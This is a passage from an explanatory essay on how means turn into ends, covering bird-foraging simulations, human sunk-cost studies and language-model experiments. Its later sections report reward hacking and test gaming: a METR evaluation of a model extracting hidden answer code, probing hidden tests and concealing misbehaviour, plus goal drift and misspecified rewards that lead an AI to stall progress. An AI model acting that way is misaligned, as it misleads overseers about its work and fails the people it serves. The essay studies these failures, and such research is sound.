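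The third reason holds up best, because more computing power can't supply missing facts. The new partner may have expected the partnership to pay for a year off, and even if she had thought harder on the day of the offer, she might not have foreseen that it would take up all her evenings. But if she still wants to write the novel and would resign once she realised this, she has only made a mistake. Wang makes a good case that no agent can avoid choosing some subgoals that harm their parent goals, but a weaker case that an agent with plenty of memory must keep pursuing them after it discovers the harm.

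### When another goal works better

An agent with limited foresight can sometimes serve a goal better by pursuing a different one. Suppose a bird stands in the middle of a row of eleven squares, with a worm at the right-hand end. The bird can see the worm but can plan only two moves ahead. If it cares only about worms, left and right look equally good until it comes within two squares of the worm, so it wanders at random. If bumping into the left-hand wall uses up a move, the bird takes 44 moves on average to reach the worm.

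A second bird has the same short foresight but likes to go wherever it has been least recently. It sets off in one direction and turns back only at the wall. It reaches the worm in 5 moves if it starts to the right and 15 if it starts to the left, for an average of 10. This is more than four times as fast as the first bird, even though the second bird doesn't care about worms.

A third bird cares only about worms and can plan five moves ahead, so it always needs five moves, and no other goal could improve on that.

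Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea in computer simulations. Their artificial bird lived in three dead-end corridors, and each time it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. Planning eight moves ahead was always enough to find food, and when the bird could plan that far or further, rewarding it only for eating worms worked best. When it couldn't plan at all, it moved at random whatever its reward. When it could plan one to seven moves ahead, it ate more if it also got an internal reward for actions it hadn't taken recently. This extra reward sometimes helped at least as much as planning two more moves ahead.

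In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could see the worm only when standing on the same square and couldn't remember where it had already looked.

| Agent | Worms per 100,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 600 |
| Cares only about worms | About 1 |
| Cares mostly about doing something it hasn't done recently | 7,450 |
| Remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 11,530 |

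Planning without the right memory was much worse than no planning. The best internal reward gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating. This reward probably worked by making up for some of the missing memory, since it depended on how recently the bird had taken each action.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a goal different from its designer's, because an agent that always finds the best way to serve a goal can't serve it better by aiming at something else. They demonstrated this only in their simple worlds. Even if it holds generally, an agent that becomes more powerful won't necessarily drop a goal that suited its old limits. If the second bird learned to plan five moves ahead but still cared only about novelty, it would continue to take 10 moves on average.

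Someone would have to change the agent's goal. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a way to adjust an agent's rewards during its lifetime, using its experience so far. The adjustments work because the designer's goal stays fixed while the agent's goal changes. A person has no such designer. If the lawyer lets herself care about her job because she can't plan every day around a distant novel, nobody else will change her back when she has the savings.

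Evolution may have worked the same way. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as a designer that selects which experiences an animal finds rewarding. They describe hungry rats that preferred exploring a new place to eating, and rats that crossed electrified grids to explore. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Unlike a conditioned reinforcer, exploration also stays rewarding without being paired with food. This kind of curiosity is not an alienated subgoal, because the animal never adopted it as a way to eat.

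Other reasons to care about something for its own sake have nothing to do with limited planning. With unlimited foresight, Railton's hedonist could predict exactly how happy loyalty would make him, but his friends would still be hurt to learn that he visited them only to make himself happy.

### Which human weaknesses would go

The mechanisms in the earlier sections have different causes, so memory and processing power would affect them differently.

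| Mechanism | Would more memory remove it? | Would more processing power remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A means keeps the value that past rewards gave it | No, since the stored value is itself a kind of memory | Often, if the person works out afresh what the means now leads to |
| People pursue points or a measure instead of what it stands for | Only a little | Only if something makes them ask what the number is for |
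| A habit continues after its reason has gone | Only with a record of the reason | Yes, if there is time to check each action |
| People choose a goal by habit and then plan for it | Only with a record of the reason | Only if they use it to reconsider the goal as well |
| Commitment and sunk costs keep people going | No | Doubtful |
| Reaching a subgoal carries an internal reward | No | It removes much of the need for the reward, but not a reward that already exists |
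| A goal doesn't come to mind when it matters | Often | Partly |
| People have come to want the means for its own sake | No | No |

The evidence that more memory and processing power would help is strongest for failures in which people don't apply a goal to what they are doing. In the letter task, people who did well on unfamiliar problems were less likely to neglect a rule they could state, and people with more working memory made fewer errors when they had to name the colour of a printed word and ignore its meaning. Planning ahead also seems to help, since people who planned more adjusted better when an outcome lost its value.

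But people often have all the ability they need and don't use it. The participants who earned too many jokes could easily have worked out how many they had time to enjoy, and a single question led most of them to do so. In the fishing game, a player could find the quicker option with a subtraction and a division. The players with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes switched more readily than healthy people, although the damage surely hadn't given them more processing power. Ability can even make matters worse when people choose a goal by habit, as the lawyer did with her billing target.

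The sunk-cost effect gives a more direct test, since ignoring what one has already spent takes very little calculation. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008) found that students with higher and lower scores on a university entrance test showed about the same sunk-cost effect. However, in *Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice?*, Richard Larrick, Richard Nisbett and James Morgan (1993) had found that more intelligent people were more likely to reason the way economists recommend, which includes ignoring sunk costs.

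The two results may differ because the researchers presented the problem differently. Some experiments show each person only one version of a problem, so nothing alerts her that past spending is the issue. A clever person who would see the mistake if she compared two versions may miss it when she sees only one, as she may in her own career.

Comparing age groups is a useful test of whether more memory and processing power would help, because working memory and mental speed usually decline in later life. In *Are Older Adults Less Subject to the Sunk-Cost Fallacy Than Younger Adults?* (2008), JoNell Strough and colleagues asked whether people would keep watching a disappointing film they had paid for. Older adults were less likely than students to let the payment influence them, despite having no advantage in processing power. They may have learned from experience, or may be less willing to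 waste an evening.

More memory and processing power would not help Mill's miser, because he has forgotten nothing and no longer wants what money can buy. If he could plan better, he would use that ability to accumulate more money.

### Language models with a temporary goal

Researchers can test some of these ideas on language models, whose instructions they control completely. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments for a fictional company, Apex Capital. In the main test, a model's final goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Its instructions were to pursue profit first, as a means to that goal. The model was then supposed to detect when, for instance, the fund had reached a certain size, sell its high-emission shares and buy low-emission ones.

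The profit phase lasted up to 64 rounds of trading, by which point the model's input contained more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers checked the next ten rounds for *goal drift*, a departure from the goal in the instructions. They compared each run with one in which the model had pursued low emissions from the beginning. For example, if the model put 80 per cent of the available money into low-emission shares in the comparison run but 60 per cent after the profit phase, its drift score would be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measured failure to sell the old shares.

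*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. It replaced the profit phases with emissions phases, so the models had to switch back to profit after 16 or 32 rounds.

| Model | Tested by | What happened after the temporary goal ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Arike and colleagues | Substantial drift after only 16 rounds |
| GPT-4o | Arike and colleagues | Substantial drift, which grew with the length of the first phase |
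| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arike and colleagues | Without outside pressure, bought almost entirely the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the old ones |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arike and colleagues | Bought the right shares in all 240 runs, with slight failures to sell in the hardest conditions |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Menon and colleagues | Recognised the change and mostly showed little drift |
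| Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Menon and colleagues | Recognised the change but drifted noticeably |

The drift in these experiments resembles subgoal alienation more closely than most laboratory results with people do, because each model had explicit instructions that one goal was only a step toward another. Those instructions remained in the text the model was working from, so the drift wasn't a simple failure of memory.

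Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of that text alone caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of those replies. They concluded that the models drifted mainly by imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour, which is similar to a habit. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

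The newer models could also adopt another model's drift. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, then let a newer model take over for ten rounds. Models that had shown almost no drift when running the fund alone often continued in the wrong direction. After the longer temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal within ten rounds. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the old ones.

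More computing helped in some of these tests. Several of the models have a "thinking" version, which works through a problem at length before acting. When the instructions changed halfway through, standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the thinking version usually switched. Thinking also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, recover from an inherited history after a 16-round temporary phase. Clearer instructions also helped. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only when told explicitly that the whole budget, including shares it already held, had to serve that goal.

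Some of what researchers call goal drift looks more like a conflict between goals. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 programming tasks in a row under an instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction was to make a payment service faster by skipping a security check, but the code contained comments in favour of keeping the check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking this instruction in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, and Grok Code Fast 1 did in one run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, all three models mostly obeyed the instruction.

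If training had already made GPT-5 mini favour security, it was moving back toward a goal it had before the experiment. In that case, the instruction to skip the check came later, and breaking it isn't subgoal alienation. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a set of tests for a related kind of behaviour, gives a warning that also applies here: such tests record what a model does, and even its written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what it is aiming at.

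### A means that was the goal from the start

This caution matters even more for a June 2026 result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

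METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. The estimate for this model was about 11 hours if its cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

A subgoal can become alienated only from a goal that the agent once had, so a high score displaced the aim of solving the problem only if the model once had that aim. If training rewarded the model for passing tests, passing them may be all it ever aimed at, and solving the problem may have been just one way to do it. The evaluation can't show whether that happened, and METR adds that the wording of a task may affect how often a model cheats. METR also observed the model concealing misbehaviour. If the model did this because it could tell what people would object to, it had enough knowledge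 and processing power to see what they wanted.

Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that a designer could cause this kind of failure by giving an AI one of the designer's own subgoals as a final goal. The AI would have the goal without the reasons for it. He thought anyone who did this deliberately would be reckless, but designers can also do it by accident.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains how an AI that learns from people's choices can mistake their means for ends. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and choose them for her health. A common method for learning what people want assumes that each choice reflects only what the person gets at the time, so an AI using it will conclude that Alice likes vegetables. It will make the same mistake with anything else she chooses for its later effects.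 More data won't correct the error, because the paper's proof already assumes an unlimited number of choices.

They then show how much harm a small confusion can do. Their example is a game with a waiting room, a ladder and a treasure. On each turn in the waiting room, the player has a 1 in 98 chance of getting onto the ladder. Each turn on the ladder takes 1 off the player's score. From there the player can stay put or go on to the treasure, which adds 20, and then return to the waiting room. On average, a player who always goes for the treasure spends 98 turns out of 100 waiting, one on the ladder and one with the treasure.

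Now suppose the designer wants the treasure, which is worth 20, but the AI has learned that each turn on the ladder is worth 1 instead of −1. It learned this because people looked pleased whenever it reached the ladder.

| Plan | Worth to the designer over 100 turns | Worth to the AI over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Go for the treasure whenever possible | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 + 1 = 21 |
| Stay on the ladder | −100 | 100 |

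The AI's best plan is to stay on the ladder forever, which is the worst possible outcome for the designer. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen no matter how slight the confusion is, if the treasure is valuable enough and the chance to reach it is rare enough.

As with the agent that circled its waypoint, greater foresight makes the problem worse. A player that considered only its next turn would leave the ladder, since 20 is more than 1. Only a player that looked further ahead would realise that leaving means a long wait for the next chance. An AI with unlimited memory and foresight would find the bad plan every time, and checking its reasoning would reveal no error, because the plan is correct given the AI's goals. Designers could avoid the problem by using the safe form of bonus described earlier, but only if they know which rewards are bonuses.

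Something similar happened in an experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018), which Marklund and colleagues describe. An AI learning from human feedback to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned rewards made the top of the ladder attractive, so the AI climbed there and stayed.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks over and over. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then gradually extend the time. An AI that had learned to value these first successes might keep asking for only one minute, because it could earn no more rewards from a patient who had recovered. The people running the service would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI might then come to value another intermediate step instead.

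Nobody knows how common such cases are. The proof covers only the three-part game, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the real reward is rare and a promising step toward it is easy to repeat.

The lawyer's career fits that description. She can finish a novel once every few years at most, but she can watch her savings grow every month. If she gets even a little satisfaction from the balance, adding up all her satisfactions may favor staying at the firm, and a more careful calculation would give the same result. She needs to check whether the balance should count at all once she has enough money to write.
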